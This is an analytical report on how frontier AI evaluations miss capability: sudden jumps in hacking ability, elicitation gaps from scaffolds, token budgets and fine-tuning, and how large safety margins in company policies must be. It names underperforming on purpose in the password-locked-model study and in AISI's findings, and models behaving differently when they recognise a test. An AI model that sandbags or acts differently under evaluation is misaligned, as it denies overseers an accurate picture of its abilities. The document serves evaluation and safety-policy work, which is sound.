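Repeating the attack 12 times also shows how reliably a model can take over this particular network, but gives little evidence of how many others it could take over. Irregular's results, in which Astra solved 38 per cent of the challenges, are a better guide to that. A criminal targeting only one company would learn more from AISI's figure if that company's network resembled Zero Energy, but a criminal willing to attack any company needs only a modest success rate across many.

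### In time for the public, late for the company

In both cases, the release decision kept outsiders from freely using the model's hacking ability before the developer knew about it, and the company gave up revenue or time to do so. The simplest version of the critics' fear is that a company will put a dangerous model on general sale because its tests found nothing. Nothing in the record suggests that this happened.

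The same decision came too late for risks inside the companies. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and discovered its most reckless behaviour through that use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level to be in place during development, yet the company had to pause work on Astra in August because some of it did not meet the new requirements. Tests can only find an ability that training has already produced, so a developer will almost certainly break a rule about development for a while unless it tightens security before tests detect the ability.

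Thresholds can also be set in the wrong place. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not among the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a real intrusion took place below the level at which the strictest rules apply. OpenAI believes its safeguards for ordinary users would have prevented the break-in, but it happened during a test that ran without them.

Outside defenders had the least notice. A company that read OpenAI's announcement on August 7 had 25 days before OpenAI declared its safeguards ready for release, and few organisations can rebuild a network in that time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13, Constantin reports, and published the result about two weeks after the model went on sale.

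A late jump in hacking ability is also unusually easy to detect, because a tester can try an attack on a copy of a browser and know within hours whether it worked. In biology, the most informative tests need human participants and take much longer, so Anthropic ran its biological trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the model and relied on quicker automated tests to argue that the final version was no more dangerous. If the last weeks of training had produced a jump in biology comparable to the one in hacking, and the automated tests did not cover it, the company could have made its decision without knowing about the jump.

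## How much ability do tests miss in a model already in hand?

Mythos Preview and Astra could do things that their predecessors could not. But a developer can also underestimate a model it has already tested, and someone may later find a way to get better work out of the same weights. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model did in a test and what someone can get it to do.

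From outside, the two kinds of surprise look alike. Suppose model A scores 20 points in January and its successor, B, scores 50 in June, after the testers have also switched to a better scaffold. If they rerun A with the new scaffold and it scores 35, then half of the 30-point rise was ability that A already had. Writing $S(m, e)$ for the score of model $m$ with elicitation method $e$, the rise splits into two parts:

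$$S(B, \text{new}) - S(A, \text{old}) = [S(A, \text{new}) - S(A, \text{old})] + [S(B, \text{new}) - S(A, \text{new})]$$

The bracket that contains only A is the part of A's elicitation gap that the new method closed. The rest is what B added. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because a better method may exist.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but could not include a French-English dictionary. By this definition, a low score never quite rules an ability out, because a reasonable prompt that nobody tried might still bring it out.

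### Compute-equivalent gain

Better prompts, tools and extra training help on different benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much they matter overall. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. If a model trained with compute $C$ does as well with some technique as a model trained with compute $C'$ does without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is

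$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The estimates came from published results rather than new experiments, and those results often gave only a minimum for the gain. For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 20 times as much training compute. The gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

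| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times higher |
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 on three kinds of benchmark | 0.1% | unchanged |
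| An agent scaffold called LATS | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5. If effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, a gain of 5 equals about seven months of progress, and a gain of 20 equals about thirteen months.

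The techniques were also cheap. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so 1 per cent would be $500,000 and 0.01 per cent would be $5,000. Improving a frontier model is therefore within the budget of many people who could never afford to train one.

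The conversion into months holds only for the benchmark used to calculate it. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and their figure for the typical gain may be too high, since researchers who invent a technique tend to publish results for tasks where it works. They also did not know how large the gain would be from combining several techniques, or whether gains grow with larger models. Some of the techniques have since become part of ordinary training. A current reasoning model works step by step without being prompted to, so a test that uses no special prompt already captures much of the gain from step-by-step prompting.

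### Prompts and scaffolds

Step-by-step prompting works because a model can build on intermediate results it has written down. A scaffold also lets the model run code, read the error message and try again.

AISI compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best outside scaffolds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, and a new model in a basic scaffold usually scored lower than the previous generation in a good one. By late 2025, the gap between basic and better scaffolds had narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark was close to saturation, or scaffold builders needed more time with the newest models.

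In a second experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold (the prompts and tools) it gave to one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Models' scores on AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks had been rising by about two points a month, so two weeks of work gained roughly as much as five months of new models, although the two sets of tasks differ. With the better scaffold, the model also needed only about 13 per cent as much computing to reach a 25 per cent success rate. Two weeks is a long time in a release schedule, but users can keep improving scaffolds for as long as a model is available.

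Scaffolds seem to help less in at least one part of biology. In an Anthropic trial, twelve biologists used Mythos Preview to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic then ran the model alone in a scaffold with more tools, to see whether the participants had failed to draw out the model's full ability. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures. Five runs are weak evidence, but a large elicitation gap of this kind would probably have shown up.

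Anthropic also asked 18 of its staff how Mythos Preview compared with an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it could already replace such a person, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspects that both numbers would fall if it questioned people more closely. Still, some of the people who knew the model best apparently thought it could do more than they had seen.

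### Larger budgets at run time

Giving a model more computing at run time takes money but almost no skill. Testers measure this computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With a larger token budget, a model can work longer on one attempt, finding and correcting its own mistakes, or make several attempts.

Giving models a larger token budget used to change test results very little, because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from errors. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual. About 8 per cent of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

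AISI found that success rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the budget, which gives a simple formula for the success rate $S$ at a budget of $B$ tokens:

$$S(B) = S(B_0) + k \log_2 \frac{B}{B_0}$$

Here $k$ is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so $k$ is about 5.4 percentage points. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would record a success rate of about 18 per cent. Getting from 30 to 35 per cent would take another 45 million tokens. Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last, and the formula gives no token budget at which a tester could be sure of having reached the model's limit.

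The costs are small for an attacker. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Testers pay far more in total because they need many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a run costs $10 and 3 per cent of runs succeed, each success costs about $330. As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer recover. An economical attacker would choose the budget where this cost is lowest, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford to spend more, so that budget does not set an upper limit on the danger.

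#### Other kinds of task

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether larger token budgets also help outside hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Published tests of the same benchmarks had used far fewer tokens, in one case 16,000. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. Models could also submit an answer, keep working and submit another. In half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been saved. These methods are deliberately simple, so the results are a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve.

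Scores in software engineering, mathematics and general expert knowledge rose substantially with larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. In medicine, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack, and does little where feedback is weak. If that is right, tests with low budgets underestimate dangerous ability more in hacking than in biology.

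Some of the measured gain depends on the testers' help. On the expert-knowledge benchmark, telling models whether an answer was right made a large difference. A model that can guess repeatedly and is told when it is right will score higher without any gain in knowledge. A hacker learns from the target whether an attempt worked, but someone asking a factual question gets no such feedback.

#### A cap that hides more each year

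AISI limited each task in its time-horizon tests for hacking to 2.5 million tokens. On its cyber ranges, where it allowed 100 million, the strongest models were still improving when they reached the limit. The smaller limit can hide a model's ability. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but AISI found that it succeeded on every attempt without the limit.

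When AISI raised the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's estimated time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is very uncertain because the longest task in the set takes an expert only 12 hours.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the cap also hid part of the growth. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that difference, a doubling time of 4.7 months would shorten to just under three months. A developer that kept its test conditions fixed for comparison would have underestimated both how capable its models were and how fast they were improving.

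AISI explains that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time it takes a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions and a week's work takes billions, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The relationship is loose, since Mythos Preview finished tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens, but testers still have a reason to raise the cap whenever they move to longer tasks.

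### Can fine-tuning bring out hidden abilities?

If a model does badly on a dangerous task, a tester can train it further on examples of that task and see whether it improves quickly. Fast improvement suggests the ability was already there. To find out how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with hidden abilities of a known size, because few natural examples exist.

They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer as well as they could if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with how well the model performed when given the password. They did this for writing programs, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

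For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others too, even when each kind had its own password. But when the task was to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning on the reference explanations left performance well below what the model could do with the password.

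The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When trained on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their own true level, however many solutions were used. Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test. The problem gets worse as models improve, because there is no good source of examples for a model whose hidden ability exceeds that of every human expert.

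Testers who lack good examples can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a right answer. In one version, the model attempts many problems, the tester keeps the best tenth of the answers and trains the model on them, and the cycle repeats. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. The method did much worse in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak model, because it produced too few correct answers to learn from.

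These experiments probably make fine-tuning look more reliable than it would be with a hidden ability that arose naturally. The researchers had first trained the models to do the tasks well, which may have left the ability easy to recover. In a small experiment with models that had never learned to show the ability openly, fine-tuning still worked but needed two to four times as many examples. This kind of fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with new tools or a better scaffold.

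AISI confirmed that models can also do badly on tests on purpose when told to, but by December 2025 it had not caught one doing so without being told. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so they may behave differently when tested.

### Elicitation compared with scale

Testers have run several generations of models on AISI's 32-step cyber range, The Last Ones, at the same token budgets, so the effect of more compute can be compared directly with the effect of better models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens therefore added about six steps, as much as replacing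 it with Mythos Preview at the larger budget. Eighteen months of new models added about eight steps at the smaller budget.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much computing at run time to keep up. At that rough rate, the 20-fold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is worth about 8.5 times the training compute, or nine to ten months of growth in effective compute. AISI's rise from 2 to 14 hours is 2.8 doublings, which would take thirteen months at one doubling every 4.7 months. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a test with a small budget can miss most of a year of progress.

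Elicitation mattered even more in older measurements. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which METR found that, for some tasks, how a model's abilities were elicited mattered much more than which version of the model was used. That fits AISI's finding that scaffolds were most valuable around the same time.

Elicitation cannot replace better models indefinitely. MIRI finds that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens in every period it examined, and that models with more training score higher at any budget. AISI saw no levelling off on its ranges up to 100 million tokens. Both findings can hold if each generation levels off later than the one before, in which case an old model gains less from a large budget than a new one. A typical elicitation gap seems to be equal to about one generation of models. A test that misses this gap will be wrong by months, and sometimes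 by about a year, but the error will not grow to several generations unless testers stop updating their methods.

### Retesting the same weights

To tell the two kinds of surprise apart, a tester has to run the old model again with the new method. Anthropic's results on one engineering task show why it also helps to run the new model both ways. The task is to speed up a small program that runs on AI chips:

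| Model | Usual scaffold | Experimental scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252 times faster | no score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 times faster | 427 times faster |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 times faster | no score |

With the usual scaffold, Mythos Preview appears to be twice as good as Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 appears to be worse than its own predecessor. With the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 beats the score that Mythos Preview later achieved with the usual one. Anthropic counts a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold one as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was below both levels in the usual test, yet the same weights could exceed both. Without a score for Mythos Preview in the experimental scaffold, nobody can say how much the new model added to what a user could achieve. (Each score is the best of a model's attempts, so luck accounts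 for some of the differences.)

Tests sometimes miss ability because the tester made a mistake. A bug had limited models in some of Anthropic's tests to about 200,000 tokens of text, even when they could handle a million. Anthropic fixed it, retested Opus 4.6, and reported that the new scores did not change any of its earlier decisions. In the same report, it admitted that late in its testing of Mythos Preview it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating its models, and that it was not confident it had found them all. Outside testers probably miss at least as much, because they usually have less time and less access than Anthropic's staff, who can inspect its models and change its tests as they like. An outside group that tested an early version of Mythos Preview on AI research called its results a lower bound on the model's ability, partly because the model had too little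 time to run experiments.

#### The later Mythos Preview

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. After AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a version saved at another point in training). This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. In three of ten attempts, it also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. AISI concluded that a notable capability jump does not always need a new release.

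The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that this failure did not prove the checkpoint was bad at attacking such equipment. Part of the apparent jump on this range may therefore reflect an ability that the first checkpoint already had but could not show.

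On the whole, though, the higher results came from a better model with the same name, not from better elicitation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint too. AISI's first results therefore understated the ability of the model that some of those partners were using, and better prompts or larger budgets would not have corrected them. The developer has to send testers the version that people will use, and send the updated version if training continues.

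#### Different remedies

Developers can handle a jump in a new model by testing the finished version before release and having safeguards ready. But a better elicitation method may appear months after release, and it can improve every similar model already in use on the same day. Developers then have to retest models they had judged safe, and their original decision should have left some room for such improvements.

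If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can limit how many tokens a customer uses or refuse to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks. It can't do either once the weights are public. A test of a downloadable model should therefore include fine-tuning and high token limits, even if the developer offers neither.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. The newest model is not always the most dangerous one, so a developer that retests only its latest model could miss an ability that an older one already has.

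### Which has caused more of the surprises?

The biggest surprises of 2026 came from new models, especially Mythos Preview and the two Astra models. Their gains on AISI's ranges were so large and abrupt that hidden ability in the older models probably doesn't explain them. But nobody has ruled out that explanation by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the best possible scaffold and a much larger budget.

The elicitation gap has mostly caused less noticeable errors. It made models look months less capable than they were, and it led AISI to underestimate how fast hacking ability was growing. Such errors are probably more common than the recorded cases. A new model gets a safety report and several outside tests when it launches, but few people have a reason to spend money on retesting last year's model, and an ability that nobody elicits goes unrecorded. The evidence from retesting models with unchanged weights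 also comes mainly from programming and hacking, where retesting is easy.

The two sources also add to each other, because the models that improve most abruptly are often the ones that gain most from a larger budget. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have reported that Mythos Preview, like every model before it, could not complete the attack.

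## Can a safety margin absorb the surprise?

A developer that cannot predict how far its next model will jump can still act while its models seem well short of danger. Companies have based safety margins on training compute, lower thresholds, and easier abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. The margin has to be wide enough for surprises like those of 2026, but a wider margin means restricting more models that turn out to be harmless.

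### A sixfold buffer in effective compute

Anthropic's first policy had the clearest numerical margin. Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

Suppose a model is just below the trigger at one test and would become dangerous at six times its current effective compute. By the next test it has four times as much, so its compute can grow by a factor of only 1.5 (6/4) before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could safely continue during testing. In a run on a fixed number of chips, compute builds up steadily, so a model that reached the second test after 60 days would reach the danger level after 90. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later allowed about a month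 for the tests and the decision, which would use up all 30 of those remaining days.

The company also tested every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it roughly doubles in three months, which would leave about a threefold margin. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's general index. By a rough conversion, that jump equals about a threefold increase in effective compute, which would have used up the margin even with quarterly tests. If effective compute had grown the full fourfold between tests, the buffer would have had to be about twelvefold to absorb the same jump.

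The 2023 policy included plans in case the buffer failed. If a model passed the danger level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers. Anthropic expected that, with the buffer, it usually wouldn't have to withdraw the model from existing customers.

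### Lower thresholds and precursors

Companies can also set a lower threshold that calls for milder measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes several policies with tiers that trigger action well before the risk becomes intolerable. At Microsoft's medium level, for example, a model gives an expert some help with a known biological or chemical threat. At its critical level, a model might make it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver one. The tiers are in a sensible order, but readers can't tell from the wording how many months of progress separate them.

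Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous ability into the skills it depends on. They borrow the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chain of events that leads to an accident. In their example, a burglar cannot rob a vault without knowing how to open locks, and cannot open locks without being able to handle tools. Similarly, a model cannot plan to undermine human oversight unless it can reason that people can affect it. Pistillo and Stix would sort such skills into zones by how close they are to the dangerous ability. A developer that found one of these skills in a model would tell a government body such as AISI before deployment.

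A skill that a dangerous ability requires can't appear after that ability, but both can first appear in the same model, which is one of the failures that Barnett and Thiergart describe. The skill can also appear far too early. Many harmless models can reason about themselves, so a developer that restricted every model with that skill would restrict nearly all of them. A useful precursor has to be necessary but still uncommon, and the developer needs some evidence of how soon the dangerous ability usually follows.

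There is now a little evidence of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks without help as a checkpoint on the way to automated AI research. A model that could not do them could not have reached either of Anthropic's research thresholds. By METR's measure, the best models had reached that range by November 2025. Eleven months later, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which may be enough to meet the company's current threshold. The measures do not match exactly, but the checkpoint seems to have provided about a year's warning.

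Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) uses "tripwire" for the dangerous ability itself, such as advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a biological weapon. The early warning comes from easier tests. For each tripwire, Karnofsky first describes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. In one example, the model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers then design cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass, so failing one is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability.

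### The European Union's rule

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must include a safety margin when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The company must also consider how accurate similar past assessments have been. After the surprises of 2026, a company would struggle to justify a margin with no allowance for a capability jump.

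The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not give a number. METR (2025) uses the same adjective in a template for companies that want to comply. Companies must describe their margins in a report that they usually submit to the EU's AI Office by the time of release.

Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The AI Office can now enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

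### How large does the margin have to be?

Besides growth until the next test and a possible jump, the margin has to cover whatever the last test failed to draw out. When ability grows by a constant factor, these allowances multiply. If ability doubles every $d$ months, the developer tests every $T$ months, a jump is worth $J$ months of normal progress, and better elicitation could multiply the measured ability by $E$, then the margin must be at least

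$$M = 2^{T/d} \times 2^{J/d} \times E$$

For hacking, $d$ can be AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. A realistic $T$ is six months, because the Code generally requires a new report on a company's most capable models at least that often. $J$ can be the seven months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Growth between tests then multiplies ability by 2.4 and the jump multiplies it by 2.8, for a total of about 6.8. If better elicitation doubles that total, the margin has to be about 14.

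These inputs are illustrative. The doubling time is for the length of hacking tasks, the seven months come from Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, and the doubling from elicitation is an assumption. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs for a developer that considers 40-hour hacking tasks dangerous. Every row with a jump uses the same jump size.

| Assumptions | Margin | Task length that should trigger action |
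|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 times | 2.9 hours |
| No jump | 5 times | 8.3 hours |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 9 times | 4.2 hours |
| Doubling time of 3 months | 22 times | 1.8 hours |
| Better elicitation multiplies ability by 7 | 48 times | 50 minutes |

The last row is realistic for a developer that tests with low token limits, because AISI's estimate for the best models rose sevenfold when AISI raised its limit. Allowing more tokens per test can therefore reduce the necessary margin more than a perfect forecast of the next jump would.

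The size of the jump is also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Mythos Preview was 3 to 13 months, which would put the margin anywhere from about 8 to 33. If safeguards take three months to prepare, a margin of 14 becomes 21. Large jumps and large elicitation gaps often occur in the same models, so it would be risky to treat them as independent errors. If they were independent, an engineer might combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (measured in doublings), which would reduce the margin from 14 to about 8.

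A margin of 14 equals almost 18 months of normal progress. OpenAI had only about six months between its first High rating in cybersecurity and its warning about Astra, which was not enough time to secure all of its internal work.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In 2025, two companies in effect used a safety margin without choosing its size. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, against misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed its threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code, as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

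Anthropic's policy already covered this situation. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the next level of safeguards and check that the model did not need an even higher level. Anthropic recognised that it might do this for "a substantial period" while models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

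If a developer must act whenever its tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, the safety margin grows when the evidence is poor. METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran up to 66 hours. A developer that considered 40-hour tasks dangerous would have had to act on this result, even though the best estimate was less than a third of the danger level. A more precise test might have ruled out that danger, so the rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests.

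However, doubt about what a model can do today is different from growth in its capabilities before the next test. Anthropic's 2025 policy included some margin for the possibility that attackers might steal a model and improve it in the months after testing. But the company only had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques. The rule therefore protected against weak evidence much more than against a sudden improvement in elicitation.

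A precaution also requires safeguards that are nearly ready. If the proper safeguards were not ready, Anthropic planned to use temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for questions in one subject. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model. Having safeguards ready is manageable when a company has spent a year preparing for a threshold, as several had in biology, but much harder when a jump takes a model past two levels at once.

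### No common unit

A margin of 14 in task length does not equal a margin of 14 in effective compute, and neither can be converted directly into a chance of catastrophe. In 2025, Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept that it might replace. It had no metric for the effect of improvements in prompts and tools, so it used elapsed time instead, with new tests after six months.

A safety margin is no easier to measure when the threshold is defined in words. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant". They also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with online resources from 2023, while Amazon and Meta use what is publicly available now. With a current baseline, a new model adds less if public tools have improved, so it can appear further from the threshold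 than its predecessor even though it is more dangerous.

Other industries often measure safety directly in terms of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, a hundredfold range. Because risk estimates for AI are still unreliable, the paper suggests that companies first choose an acceptable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

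This is a good way to decide where the danger level should be. Months of progress are probably the most practical unit for the margin itself, because test intervals and the time needed to prepare safeguards are already measured in months. Converting the margin into months still depends on a doubling time that AISI has already had to revise once.

### False alarms

If no jump comes and the last test missed nothing, a developer with a margin of 18 months will restrict its models more than a year before it needs to. Restrictions on hacking would also shut out some defenders looking for flaws in their own software. Karnofsky accepts that delaying useful products can be very costly, and would reserve tripwires for threats that could do at least $10 billion of damage and are hard to guard against. A company can adopt a cheap safeguard as soon as the threat seems plausible.

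Companies can reduce the cost by responding in stages. Suppose a successful attack would cause $10 billion of damage and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model makes one possible. A measure that prevents the attack, such as better monitoring or an early start on safeguards, is then worthwhile if it costs less than $10 million. Restrictions that cost $1 billion in lost use would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 10 per cent. A company with a wide margin can therefore begin preparing when a model reaches the outer part of it, and restrict users only when the evidence is stronger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses a similar approach for automated research, where the company may add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

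Staged responses do not help much with a very large jump, because a model may go from the outer part of the margin to the danger level in one release. But the company would at least have started preparing, and if the alarm had proved false, it could have avoided the most expensive part of the response.

### Pressure to spend the margin

When a test triggers, the company knows that the model is probably not dangerous yet, because of the margin, and it knows what a delay will cost. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been "overly conservative". If the real buffer turned out to be more than sixfold and the model was not close to dangerous, the company could write new tests, update the policy and continue.

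This is reasonable when a test is too cautious, and a company that never corrected such tests would waste much of the benefit of its models. But the company that wants to continue also judges the test. Measuring the margin in risk would not solve the problem, because risk thresholds could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU lets companies choose how much risk to accept but makes them define their risk tiers in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This protects the safety margin less, because the Code sets no minimum size for it. A company could keep its tiers and argue that a narrower margin had become appropriate. It would have to defend that argument in its report to the AI Office, so the protection depends largely on whether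 the AI Office asks for the company's calculation.

### Tests that run out before the threshold

A margin also requires a test that can measure capability across the whole margin. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that easy tests were adequate because models still failed them, but that once models improved, the results would neither reassure nor clearly indicate danger. AISI's hacking set, which stops at 12-hour tasks, has nearly reached that point. If danger began at 40-hour tasks, the set could not distinguish a model that had just reached 12-hour tasks from one that was already dangerous.

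Limit evals are meant to fill this gap. If a model passes the hardest test anyone can run, Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability. But a test as hard as the dangerous task leaves no margin, because a model that passes it may already be dangerous. The developer also needs tests at intermediate levels, such as 5, 10 and 20 hours, and must have them ready before its models reach those levels. At the current pace, models soon pass these tests too. AISI took slightly longer to build the Zero Energy test than the doubling time it estimates for hacking, and the first Astra model solved it.

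## Would more frequent testing close the gap?

Part of a safety margin covers growth in ability between tests, so a developer that tests more often can use a narrower margin. The part that covers a capability jump is harder to reduce, because a jump usually comes with a new model and retesting the old one will not reveal it.

### What sets off a new test

The earliest policies tied new tests to effective compute, but each company chose a different multiple. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests after any increase of more than twofold, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a twofold increase takes about three months, a fourfold increase about six, and a sixfold increase about eight. Because the growth rate is uncertain,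 the fourfold increase could take from five to seven months.

A rule that requires a test each time compute grows by a set multiple spaces the tests unevenly within a single training run. If a 90-day run uses a fixed number of chips and has a test on the last day, a fourfold rule would put the previous test on about day 22 and the one before that on about day 6. The longest stretch without a test therefore comes at the end. That is reasonable if each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of ability. But post-training also comes late, and effective compute captures little of the ability it adds.

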